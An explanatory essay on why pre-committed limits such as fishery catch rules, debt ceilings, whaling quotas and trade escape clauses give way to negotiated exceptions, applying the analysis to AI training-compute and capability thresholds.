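# Pre-committed limits on AI compute and capabilities, and why negotiated exceptions tend to override them

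## What a pre-committed limit is and the ways it gives way

A pre-committed limit is a ceiling, or a rule for calculating one, that people agree on before they face the decision it governs. Governments set such limits on the tonnage of fish their fleets may land, on public borrowing and on the size of nuclear tests. Since 2023 governments and AI companies have set similar limits for AI, some on the computation used to train a model and some on what the finished model can do. A limit is easy to accept while it is higher than anything its parties want to do. It is tested at decision time, when it would change what a person, company or government does and they can keep it, alter it or ignore it.

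Any limit needs someone to set the number or formula, someone to measure the quantity, and someone to decide whether to act on the result. In fisheries the number is the total allowable catch (TAC), the tonnage of a fish stock that fleets may take in a set period. Ministers or commissioners traditionally set it each year after hearing from scientists. Under a harvest control rule, they agree in advance on a formula that turns each new estimate of the stock's state into a catch limit. *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* (Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues, 2016), a review of six fisheries, argues that this shifts the politics from the yearly tonnage to the choice of formula, which pushes politicians to think further ahead. It compares the managers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

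### A harvest control rule in numbers

The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's *Resolution 16/02 On Harvest Control Rules for Skipjack Tuna* (2016) contains a rule simple enough to work by hand. Every three years scientists estimate the mass of mature fish in the sea and the mass there would be if nobody had ever fished. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the stock's status. At 40% or above, fleets may fish at the full target rate, which is the share of the stock they could take each year while holding it at 40%. Below 40% the permitted rate falls in a straight line until it reaches zero at 10%. For any status *s* between those two points:

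share of the target rate = (*s* − 0.10) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10)

A stock at 25% gives 0.15 ÷ 0.30, so the fleets may fish at half the target rate. The catch limit is the permitted rate multiplied by the current stock, and it therefore falls faster than the rate does. Take an invented stock that would weigh 1,000,000 tonnes if nobody fished it, with a target rate of 30% a year:

| Stock, as share of unfished size | Share of target rate | Permitted rate | Catch limit (tonnes) |
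|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 30% | 150,000 |
| 40% | 100% | 30% | 120,000 |
| 30% | 67% | 20% | 60,000 |
| 25% | 50% | 15% | 37,500 |
| 20% | 33% | 10% | 20,000 |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Between 40% and 25% the stock shrinks by three eighths and the catch limit by more than two thirds.

The commission's members also restricted the formula. No new limit may differ from the previous one by more than 30% or exceed 900,000 tonnes. If the invented stock dropped from 40% to 25% between two assessments, its limit would go from 120,000 tonnes to 84,000, more than double what the sloping line gives. If the stock then stayed at 25%, the limit would not reach 37,500 tonnes until the fourth assessment, nine years after the first cut. Fleets that landed the extra fish would be following the rule, because the members wrote the delay into it for the sake of stability. At 10%, the 30% restriction no longer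 applies, and the limit goes straight to zero for everyone except subsistence fishers. Kvamsdal and colleagues found provisions that loosen the link between the estimate and the catch in all six fisheries they studied.

The skipjack rule also lets the commission's scientists advise different measures in "exceptional circumstances", such as a severe environmental disturbance. This is an escape clause, a provision written into the limit from the start that says when and how people may exceed it. It is a loose one because it doesn't define how severe a disturbance must be. In a negotiated exception, the parties or their enforcers agree at or near decision time to let someone exceed the limit.

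### Five ways past a limit

When a limit starts to bite, the people it binds can get past it in five ways.

- They can grant an exception, which leaves the limit in place and lets someone exceed it this once. Norway and Russia allow their shared catch of Northeast Arctic cod to change by no more than 10% a year, and they set that provision aside to raise the 2009 catch.
- They can write a new number. In July 2025 the US Congress raised the ceiling on federal borrowing by $5 trillion, six months after the debt had reached the old one of $36.1 trillion, according to Brookings' *What is the federal debt ceiling?* (2017), an explainer that its editors have kept up to date.
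- They can redefine the measure or the threshold. In 2005 EU governments made a budget balance adjusted for the economic cycle the main reference for national budgets, while the 3% ceiling on the plain deficit stayed on the books.
- They can withdraw. Japan left the international whaling convention on 30 June 2019 and then set a quota of its own for its own waters, as *Japan's Whaling and Duty to Cooperate with the IWC* (2020) recounts.
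- They can simply not comply. In 2005 fleets landed an estimated 166,000 tonnes of Northeast Arctic cod that they never reported.

In practice people combine these. The U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit* counts together the 78 acts of Congress since 1960 that raised the limit, extended it temporarily or revised its definition. Fear that members will withdraw can also protect those who break the rules. According to *Cheaters Sometimes Prosper*, a history of the International Whaling Commission, members had firm evidence that the Soviet Union and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis were breaking the whaling rules, but mostly did nothing because they feared that a confrontation would drive the Soviets out and that other whaling states would follow.

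### Why compliance figures catch only some of them

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) adopts a definition of compliance as conformity between behaviour and a rule. Checking compliance with a limit means comparing a measured quantity with the limit in force. Either the measurement or the limit can change, and the cod figures that Kvamsdal and colleagues tabulate include an example of each.

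For 2009 the harvest control rule gave a catch of 473,000 tonnes, but Norway and Russia agreed on 525,000. The fleets landed 523,000, which was within the agreed limit but about 11% above the rule's figure. For 2005 the agreed limit was 485,000 tonnes and reported landings were 475,000, but the scientists' estimate of unreported fish brings the total to 641,000, nearly a third over the limit. Comparing only the official landings with the official limits would miss both overshoots.

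Compliance figures don't show that a limit has been changed, just as they don't show that an exception has been granted. A chart of US federal borrowing against the ceiling in force at the time would show a limit that held, but not how often Congress had raised it. After a withdrawal, there is no limit to compare the behaviour with. Plain non-compliance is the only route the usual figures are meant to catch, and they catch it only when someone other than the violator does the measuring. Raustiala notes that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale catches to appear compliant.

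Counting methods differ, though. The European Commission's *Compliance Tracker*, compiled by the secretariat of the EU's independent fiscal board, compares each country's budget with the main numerical limits in the EU rules, regardless of whether the country had a legal excuse, so a granted exception counts as a miss. A redefinition is harder to see, because the compilers adopt each reform of the rules, including the one in 2024, and then judge governments by the new version.

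Near-perfect compliance can also mean that a limit never required anyone to change what they were doing. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, Raustiala writes, governments set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, and whalers almost always met them. A published formula helps show whether a limit gave way, because it gives the figure that would have applied had nobody changed it. Here, the formula's 473,000 tonnes can still be compared with the 525,000.

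### Compute limits and capability limits

For AI, the easiest quantity to limit is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the computation used to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

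A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply, such as reporting the model to a regulator or testing it for dangerous abilities, while a compute cap is an amount above which nobody may train at all. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) draw the same distinction in *How to Catch a GPU* between "regulated" thresholds, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring, and "strict" thresholds, which prohibit the activity. The limits governments have set so far, at 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and at 10²⁶ in a US order that President Trump has since revoked, are compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues propose one of each, with approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP and a ban above 10²⁴.

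A company can train past a threshold without breaking any rule as long as it carries out the duties that the threshold triggers, so a threshold fails when someone waives those duties or raises the threshold itself. A cap fails as soon as anyone trains past it, even with permission.

Either line depends on how people count computation, and they have not agreed on a method. According to the law journal article, estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, when a model learns from a very large amount of data. The EU's law also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Scher and colleagues would have an inspector count operations both as they ran and as their equivalent in a standard number format, then take the higher figure, which removes one way of shrinking the total. None of the existing regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares attaches a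 duty to the computation a model uses to answer questions after training, although more of it can make the same model more capable.

Compute is attractive as a limit because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. The developer chooses the model's size and the quantity of data while planning, and has to reserve the chips in advance. The model's abilities, in the words of the law journal article, "can only reliably be determined ex post". Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero at arithmetic, and then performance jumped in versions trained with more than about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way the tests are scored, but a regulator who cares whether an answer is right still has to deal with them. Work after training adds further uncertainty, since by the article's estimate current methods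 can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities but settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

Compute is a rough proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns against using it alone, partly because it doesn't account for how widely people use a model. A compute limit can also loosen as algorithms improve. The law journal article cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. At that pace, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would match one trained three years earlier with 16 times as many. Whoever maintains the limit may therefore have to lower the number to keep it equally strict. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accordingly calls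 for regulators to have the power to revise thresholds quickly, guided by tests of what models can do. But regulators could use the same power to raise a threshold when it became inconvenient, and outsiders would need to know their reasons to tell whether they were updating the limit or abandoning it.

The alternative is a capability threshold, a described ability of a model, such as finding unknown software flaws unaided, that triggers required safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a company policy that ties such thresholds to safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes all three as triggers for stronger security and tighter controls on release. These thresholds track the danger more directly than compute caps do, but they are harder to measure. Testers have no standard method, they can show that a model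 has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one, and the choice of tests can determine whether a model counts as crossing the threshold. The company that wrote the threshold also largely runs the tests and decides how to respond to the results. A developer typically learns that it has crossed a capability threshold only after it has paid to train the model, whereas it meets a compute cap before paying for the training run.

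The three main explanations of why limits give way differ on what an exception does to a limit. In the first, the exception is itself the failure. People who planned sensibly beforehand will want something different when the limit applies, so they keep it only if they remove their own ability to choose otherwise. In the second, a well-designed exception lets a limit survive, because nobody can foresee every case and parties abandon limits that are too rigid. In the third, design matters little. A limit lasts as long as its parties gain more from keeping it than from breaking it, and that balance has usually shifted by the time they are negotiating an exception.

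## The view that limits fail because the choice is reopened

People often know in advance that they will want to break a resolution, and sometimes they can arrange things so that they can't. Thomas Schelling, an economist best known for his work on bargaining and arms control, treated the smoker's struggle as another conflict of that kind. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* opens with Ulysses and the Sirens and moves on to New Year's resolutions, where Schelling observes that more people give up smoking at New Year than on any other day, and many relapse before January is out. As a review in Partisan Review (1984) explains, he suggested seeing one person as a sequence of selves with opposing aims. The selves are never present together, so they cannot negotiate, and the earlier one has to act alone, for instance by hiding the cigarettes.

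Many writers have applied the idea of precommitment to states. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) describes their view that a people adopts a constitution to protect itself against its own predictable tendency to make unwise decisions. Elster traces the analogy back to Spinoza, who noted that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but did not give them the power to repeal established laws.

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best beforehand is no longer the one the planner prefers when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen in two ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

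### Present bias

Some people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Suppose exceeding a limit brings a gain of 10 at once and a loss of 15 some years later, and these people count anything in the future at half its value. Well before the limit applies, the gain and the loss are both in the future and count as 5 and 7.5, so these people agree to the limit. On the day it applies, the gain counts as 10 and the loss still counts as 7.5, so they now prefer to exceed the limit, although they have learned nothing new.

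Wanting a limit in advance and then rejecting it when the time comes requires a sudden drop in value between "now" and "later". Ordinary impatience isn't enough, because someone who discounts by the same proportion for every year of delay compares the gain and the loss in the same ratio whenever they look, so they either want the limit throughout or never want it. Simon (1990), in *The Theory of Binding Commitments Simplified and Extended*, credits the economist Robert Strotz with a formal model of such situations that doesn't treat a person as several selves.

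### Expecting the government to give way

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a version of the problem that involves no bias. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the government cares about the future, knows the effects of its actions and has the same aims throughout. Their example is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Once houses are built, however, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build houses there, and the army engineers then build the levees.

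Some invented figures illustrate why the government cannot simply refuse to build levees. Suppose the owners gain 20 from living on the plain, floods cost them 100 if there are no levees, and levees cost taxpayers 60. The total is 0 with no houses, 20 − 60 = −40 with houses and levees, and 20 − 100 = −80 with houses and no levees. Once the houses stand, the government does better to build the levees. The owners, who pay nothing for them, end up 20 ahead, and the country ends up 40 worse off than if nobody had moved in. If people had been sure that no levees would be built, they would have stayed away to avoid a loss of 80.

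Kydland and Prescott put this in general form for two periods. Let *p₂* be the government's later policy, *x₁* and *x₂* what people do in each period, and *S* the welfare of society. A government that chooses *p₂* when the second period arrives takes *x₁* as settled, and picks the policy for which

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0

A government planning from the start also has to count the effect of its expected later policy on what people do first. That adds a term to the left-hand side:

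(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

In the flood plain example, this term stands for the houses that people build because they expect levees. The two policies agree only if the term is zero. The authors stress that the trouble "is not due to myopia", since the later government considers the whole future but has no reason to consider how its decision affects choices people have already made. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

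Kydland and Prescott mainly applied their argument to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its usual level only when prices rise faster than people expected, so a government is tempted to raise inflation unexpectedly. People come to expect this, and the country gets higher inflation with no extra jobs. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize called the time consistency problem the key insight of their paper.

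A fishing catch limit could fail in the same way. If boat owners expect ministers to raise the limit, they will order more boats, and the idle boats then become a reason for ministers to raise it.

### The whaling pledge of 1960

In 1960 the International Whaling Commission promised to follow scientific advice it had not yet received, and set itself a deadline. The biologist Sidney Holt, one of the scientists who gave the advice, describes the episode in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*.

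The Commission limited the Antarctic catch in blue whale units, each worth one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. The limit was 16,000 units in 1946 and still 15,000 in 1959. In 1954, the Commission's scientists had thought that 11,000 to 12,000 might be sustainable. Norway and the Netherlands left in 1959 during a quarrel over how to divide the catch between countries.

In June 1960 the remaining members adopted two British suggestions. They suspended the limit, to give the whaling countries time to settle their shares and to encourage the two countries that had left to return. They also agreed to appoint three independent scientists and declared that they would bring the catch limit into line with the findings by 31 July 1964. Nobody voted against the pledge, but Japan supported it only in principle. It later emerged that its delegation would not make the kind of commitment a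 pre-committed limit requires, "to act on scientific advice which had not yet been formulated".

The whaling countries failed to release £8,000 for the work in time, which delayed it by at least a year. In 1963 the scientists reported that fin whales, then the mainstay of the catch, could sustain about 5,000 kills a year, or 2,500 units. The stock would recover only if the fleets took substantially fewer. Blue and humpback whales needed complete protection, and they had no estimate for sei whales.

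All but the last of the catches below come from the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LVI* (1965). The last comes from Holt, who lists it under 1966/67. It belongs to 1965/66, because he compares it with a sperm whale catch from 1964/65 that he calls the previous season's.

| Season | Scientists' figure (units) | Limit adopted (units) | Catch (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
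| 1960/61 | None yet | Suspended | 16,434 |
| 1961/62 | None yet | Suspended | 15,253 |
| 1962/63 | None yet | 15,000 | 11,306 |
| 1963/64 | 2,500 for fin whales | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1964/65 | 2,500 for fin whales | None; voluntary 8,000 | 6,986 |
| 1965/66 | About 2,500 in all, unless members made later cuts binding | 4,500 | 4,089 |

During the suspension, the members asked each whaling country to take no more than it had in 1959/60. The national ceilings for 1961/62, listed in the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics* (1963), add up to 17,780 units, well above the suspended limit.

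When the scientists reported in 1963, Japan and the Soviet Union proposed a limit of 10,000 units. Other proposals were for 4,000 and 12,000. Under the treaty, any government could exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. Holt says that many commissioners who wanted 4,000 voted for 10,000 because they expected at least three whaling countries to object to the lower figure, which would have brought back the old limit of 15,000. At the same meeting, the members reaffirmed the 1960 pledge by a show of hands.

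The June 1964 meeting in Sandefjord, Norway, was the last before the deadline. The United States and Australia proposed 4,000 units, falling to 3,000 and then 2,000 in the next two seasons. Norway and Iceland proposed 6,000, and Japan and the Soviet Union 8,500. After these failed, the Netherlands and Norway proposed 8,000, which also fell short of the three-quarters majority that the treaty required. The four countries still whaling in the Antarctic (Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the Soviet Union) opposed the American figures, while the non-whaling countries would not vote for much more than the evidence supported. The 10,000 limit had covered a single season, so the Commission now had no limit, and the four whaling countries agreed on 8,000 among themselves.

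The whaling countries said that their industries were in too poor a condition to afford deeper cuts. Uncertainty about the science does not explain the vote. John Gulland, who had joined the three scientists as a fourth, recalls in *The Plight of the Whales* "little or no argument" with the findings. The scientists' forecast of the previous season's fin whale catch had been off by only 150 whales in nearly 14,000.

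At a special meeting in May 1965 the United States asked for a catch limit of 3,000 units, Norway and the Soviet Union for 4,000, and Japan for 4,500 with conditions attached. The members agreed unanimously on 4,500. They also made a new promise, written into the treaty's schedule that summer, that by 1967/68 the catch would be below what the fin and sei stocks could sustain, "on the basis of more precise scientific evidence". A British minister welcomed the result in Parliament (Hansard, 1965). *The New Whaling Agreements* (1965), a report in the conservation journal Oryx, described it as more for the whalers now and a promise to be less greedy later. The chairman of the Commission's scientific committee resigned, saying he would not preside over a committee whose advice the Commission continually ignored.

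Comparing 10,000 with 2,500 somewhat overstates the gap, because the limit also covered sei whales. In 1966 scientists put the sustainable catch of both species together at 3,000 to 3,500 units, so the 1963 limit was about three times too high. The fleets as a whole caught less than the limit in every season from 1962/63 on. But the limit did hold back Japan and the Soviet Union in 1964/65, when each filled 99% of its share, while Norway filled 57%.

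The whaling governments weighed an immediate loss more heavily than a larger one later, as present bias would predict. The evidence that people invested because they expected the limit to give way is weaker. The number of boats hunting for the Antarctic factory ships rose from 220 to 261 in the two years after the pledge, and Oryx lists the money Japan had already spent on its fleet among the country's reasons for wanting a high quota. But the Soviet Union added the most boats, and it had reserved the right to expand in a 1958 deal, before the pledge.

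The whaling companies may also never have wanted the limit. Holt recounts the mathematician Colin Clark's result that if a stock grows slowly compared with what money earns elsewhere, it is most profitable to deplete the stock and invest the proceeds. Whales breed slowly enough for this to apply. A company that reasoned this way would have wanted the same thing in 1960 as in 1964, so its preferences would not have been time-inconsistent.

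### Taking the decision away

If limits fail because the choice is reopened, the remedy is to leave as little as possible to decide once a limit applies. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one, and procedures that make the rules slow and difficult to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggest that Congress could pass rules for taxes, spending and the money supply that take effect only after two years.

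The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a rule of no flood relief with one that, like a harvest control rule, sets out in advance how to respond in different circumstances. Governments can also delegate the decision to people who gain nothing from giving way, as many have done by letting independent central banks set interest rates.

The whaling commissioners left only the estimate to scientists. Each new limit still needed a three-quarters vote, so a few whaling countries could block a cut, and when they did so in 1964, no limit was set. If the pledge had made the scientists' figure take effect unless three quarters of the members voted otherwise, those countries would have needed to win that vote to catch more.

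Delay works well against present bias. If an exception can't take effect for two years, then on the day people ask for one, the gain and the loss both lie in the future. They count as 5 and 7.5 again, so the limit looks worth keeping. Delay also works on inflation, since a government can't surprise anyone with two years' notice. It helps much less on the flood plain, where a government facing finished houses would rather have levees in two years than never, and the owners know it. The penalty needed also differs between cases. An immediate penalty of just over 2.5 is enough to keep the limit in the first example, but it would take a penalty of more than 40 to make the government on the flood plain refuse to build the levees.

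The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* argues that fishing rules agreed in advance "help avoid costly and difficult political negotiations". The study it cites compares types of rule for tuna and finds that sliding rules generally leave more fish in the sea than constant ones, for slightly lower catches. The study doesn't test whether managers stop bargaining once they have a rule. Norway and Russia had a rule for cod in 2009 and still negotiated a higher catch.

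### Undoing a commitment

Ulysses could not act on his change of mind because his crew held the ropes and had wax in their ears. Most people who bind themselves have nobody else to enforce the promise, which is the basic problem with binding oneself, according to notes on the political theorist Stephen Holmes in adambrown.info's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. The law rarely helps. In an example from Partisan Review, someone who overeats cannot sentence his future self to a stay on a "fat farm". Even when there is a crew, Pelc (2026) asks his students in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

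Governments and companies usually keep the power to undo their own decisions. A legislature that imposes a two-year delay on itself can repeal the delay. Any whaling government could object to a new limit, or leave the treaty at six months' notice. A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Defenders of the commitment view can reply that a commitment device doesn't need to be unbreakable, as long as breaking the limit leaves the party worse off than keeping it. Whether the limit holds would then depend less on the rule itself than on whoever imposes the penalty.

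Elster used the Ulysses story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) but later came to doubt whether self-binding describes politics. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to Elster (2000), he says a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip helped change his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. In a passage that survives in Spanish translation, he adds that treating a group as one large individual can be very misleading.

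The whaling pledge mostly supports Seip's view. Canada proposed it, South Africa seconded it and the American delegation worked for it behind the scenes, and none of the three countries had a fleet in the Antarctic. Britain, which suggested the pledge, had a fleet there but sold its last expedition to Japan in 1963. Of the four countries that blocked the cut in 1964, only the Soviet Union had accepted the pledge in 1960 without a recorded reservation. Norway and the Netherlands had been outside the Commission when it made the pledge, and Japan had agreed only in principle.

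## The view that exceptions make limits workable

In 1960 Japan declined to bind itself to advice that scientists had not yet written. It may have been protecting its fleet, but the objection had some merit, because anyone who accepts a limit years ahead is guessing at the conditions in which it will apply. Defenders of exceptions argue that parties will sign stricter limits if they know they can lawfully depart from them when the guess turns out badly wrong.

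The political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal drew on these ideas to conjecture that states build more flexibility into treaties when the future is more uncertain and when they find it harder to agree on how to divide the gains. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) supports both conjectures with a formal model. If a treaty fixes the division of gains for decades, each side has reason to hold out for better terms, and they may never sign. An escape clause makes the opening terms less final, so each side has less reason to hold out.

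States can also make a treaty flexible by giving it an expiry date or planning to renegotiate it. Rosendorff and Milner think these methods are more burdensome than an escape clause, which leaves the rest of the bargain alone. They point out that almost all trade agreements have escape clauses, while the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons did not, and suggest that governments find domestic pressure for trade protection especially hard to predict. They say this pattern fits their theory but leave a systematic test to others.

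### An override at a fixed price

The economist Susanne Lohmann studied the problem in central banking in 1992. A government tempted to create inflation can restrain itself by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. But such a banker will respond too little to a severe economic shock. In Lohmann's model, the government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using that power harms the government.

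A simple example shows how the loss from overriding a limit restricts overrides to large shocks. Suppose that when conditions differ from those expected by *s*, keeping the limit causes a loss of *s*², while overriding it removes the mismatch but causes a loss of 4. After a shock of 1, the government keeps the limit because the loss is only 1. After a shock of 3, keeping it would cause a loss of 9, so the government overrides it and accepts the loss of 4. The two losses are equal at a shock of 2, so only larger shocks lead to an override. If shocks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely, the average loss is 7.5 without the override and 3.25 with it.

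Lowering the penalty for an override to 1 would allow overrides for every shock above 1, and raising it to 25 would prevent them for every shock up to 5. With no penalty, there would be no limit, and the government would again face the temptation it wanted to resist.

In Lohmann's model the government doesn't have to dismiss the banker, who can see when dismissal is coming and gives way just enough to prevent it. With the figures above, a banker facing a shock of 3 would adjust policy by 1, leaving a mismatch of 2 and a loss of exactly 4 for the government. Facing a shock of 5, the banker would adjust by 3. Someone who counted only overrides would find none, although policy had moved a long way from the original limit.

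The penalty for overriding a limit works as intended only if people expect the government to override it as rarely as it should. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) examines governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but can change it if they accept a political penalty. Workers who expect a devaluation also expect higher prices, so they ask for higher wages now. If the exchange rate stays fixed, those wages reduce employment, which gives the government a stronger reason to devalue.

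In the earlier example, the workers' expectation would add to the mismatch. If it adds 2, the loss from keeping the limit is (*s* + 2)², which is more than 4 for every shock above zero. The penalty for the override is still 4, so the government now uses it whenever conditions are even slightly worse than planned. If devaluations then become frequent enough to justify the workers' expectation, nobody has reason to revise it. The same penalty can therefore lead to either an override reserved for emergencies or one that everybody expects to be used.

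Obstfeld finds that the bad outcome can be far worse than a permanently fixed exchange rate. Unemployment and interest rates may stay too high even in years without a devaluation, because people keep preparing for one. He thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment was 12% in 1989 against a European Community average of 9.6%, though he also noted Italy's large public debt.

He adds that the penalty has to fall on the policymaker, because a penalty on the whole country cannot by itself bring the government's choice into line with the country's interests. His example is a salary cut that goes back into the public budget.

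### Paying to escape a trade agreement

Rosendorff and Milner apply the idea of a price to two countries that enforce their own trade agreement. Each would like to protect its own industry while the other keeps its market open, but both do better with open markets than when both have barriers. Sometimes a domestic industry pushes unusually hard for protection. Without an escape clause, a government that gives in breaks the agreement, and the other may retaliate permanently.

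With an escape clause, a government can raise a trade barrier for a limited period, pay a visible penalty and return to the agreement in good standing. The other government tolerates this because it may need the same relief later. Nobody has to force the first government to pay, because it would lose the benefits of future cooperation if it didn't. The international institution only has to check that the government has paid and tell the others.

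Suppose that future cooperation is worth 10 to a government and that the penalty is 4:

- If protection would bring a gain of 3, the government leaves its market open.
- If the gain is 7, it pays 4, protects the industry and then returns.
- Even at a gain of 15, it does better to pay 4 and return than to break the agreement and lose 10.

At a penalty of 12, a government facing a gain of 11 would break the agreement altogether rather than accept the penalty for using the escape clause. At a penalty of 0.5, governments would use the clause almost constantly, leaving little cooperation to protect. In the full model, the value of future cooperation depends on how often governments use the clause, but a moderate penalty is still best.

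The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, gave governments several ways out of their commitments, on different terms. A government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporting country, for instance by lowering another barrier, or accept equivalent barriers against its own exports. A government that accused foreign firms of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices, owed no compensation. Some economists have called such complaints "a poor man's" escape clause.

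Governments seem to have used the dumping rules, the easier exit, more often than the escape clause. In the United States, 92 cases began under the domestic version of the escape clause between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries won protection. Worldwide, governments had used the dumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. These figures fit the prediction, but they cover different countries and periods, so they don't show how strongly the ease of an exit affects its use.

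### When only the tempted party knows

In the models so far, a government has reason to use an exception when its need is large, but an outsider can't check whether the need is real. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study trade agreements in which each government alone knows how much political pressure it faces, and so can claim an emergency whenever it wants relief.

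Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask what rule is best in such a case. Their main example is a person who is tempted to save too little, but they also apply their analysis to public spending, where a government learns each year how much the country needs public services. Citizens can't observe this need, and they know the government values spending more than they do. They can rule out any options in advance, but they can't make payments depend on the true need.

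Suppose the government's bias makes it treat every need as 25% greater than it is, and that true needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. When the true need is 1.2, the government wants to spend what an unbiased government would spend at 1.5, the highest possible need. When the true need is above 1.2, it wants to spend more than any real need could justify, so the citizens lose nothing by refusing the excess.

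The best cap is lower than that. By the condition in the paper, it should be the spending level appropriate for the average need of the governments it holds back, which here is 1.25. The biased government reaches this cap when its true need is 1.0, and needs between 1.0 and 1.5 average 1.25.

The cap therefore holds the government back half the time, and it is too tight when the need is 1.5. The citizens still shouldn't grant an exception then, because a government with a need of 1.2 would also claim a need of 1.5. The rule is flexible in that the government can spend as it likes below the cap, but it never allows spending above the cap.

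Amador and colleagues show that a plain cap is best only if large needs don't become rare too quickly. With the bias in this example, the likelihood of a need must fall by no more than about 6% for each 1% increase in its size. When the bias is small, almost any pattern of needs meets this condition. When the condition fails, a more complicated rule does better. They also considered rules that deter false claims by making the government waste money, and found that the best rule never does this when the condition holds.

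The result depends on the need being private. If an outsider could verify it, the citizens could write the appropriate spending for each need into the rule and avoid the temptation. So the case for an exception is much stronger when someone other than the applicant can test the claim.

That model also assumes that the government obeys the cap. Halac and Yared (2022) drop this assumption in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*. In their model, the government can borrow as much as it wants, and society can only impose penalties, which are limited in size and hurt society too. They cite International Monetary Fund data showing that governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time.

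If the largest penalty is severe enough, the earlier cap still works. If it isn't, the best rule under a similar condition on needs is a looser deficit limit, with the largest available penalty for any breach. A smaller penalty for a smaller breach would be a mistake, because punishing breaches would still harm society and fewer governments would keep to the limit.

Society can then set either a limit loose enough that the government never breaks it, or a tighter one that the government will break in the worst years and be penalized for breaking. The tighter limit is better when penalties are weak and severe needs are rare, since it restrains the government in most years and society seldom has to punish. If severe needs come often, the harm from repeated punishment adds up and the looser limit is better.

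A breach can therefore be part of a good rule if accepting it keeps the limit tight the rest of the time. Halac and Yared note that such a rule can also be described as a limit with an escape clause that carries a penalty. But the penalty may fail to bring a government back within the limit. They report that Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and that the next administration continued to ignore it.

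### Methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol

The strongest practical case for exceptions comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, fungi and weeds, but it also destroys ozone. Farmers injected it into the soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and millers used it to clear pests from buildings. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would cut their production and imports in steps from the 1991 level, reaching zero in 2005. Developing countries had until 2015.

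At the same meeting they wrote an escape clause for "critical uses." To use it, a government had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that users had no technically and economically feasible substitute that was acceptable for health and the environment. It also had to show that users were limiting their use and emissions, that existing stocks could not meet the need, and that it was working to develop alternatives and get them approved.

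Growers applied to their own governments, which sent requests to the treaty's secretariat. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a group of specialists, examined each request and could recommend a smaller amount. The parties then decided together, normally for one year at a time.

The first round nearly broke down. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States asked for about 9,900 tonnes, or 39% of what it had consumed in 1991. The treaty had allowed 30% in 2003 and 2004. The parties failed to agree in Nairobi in November 2003 and had to call the first extraordinary meeting in the treaty's history, held in Montreal in March 2004.

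There they allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes, but it could produce or import no more than 30% of the 1991 level and had to take the rest from stocks. Later additions brought the American total for 2005 to about 9,550 tonnes, more than half of the roughly 16,000 tonnes the parties exempted for all countries that year.

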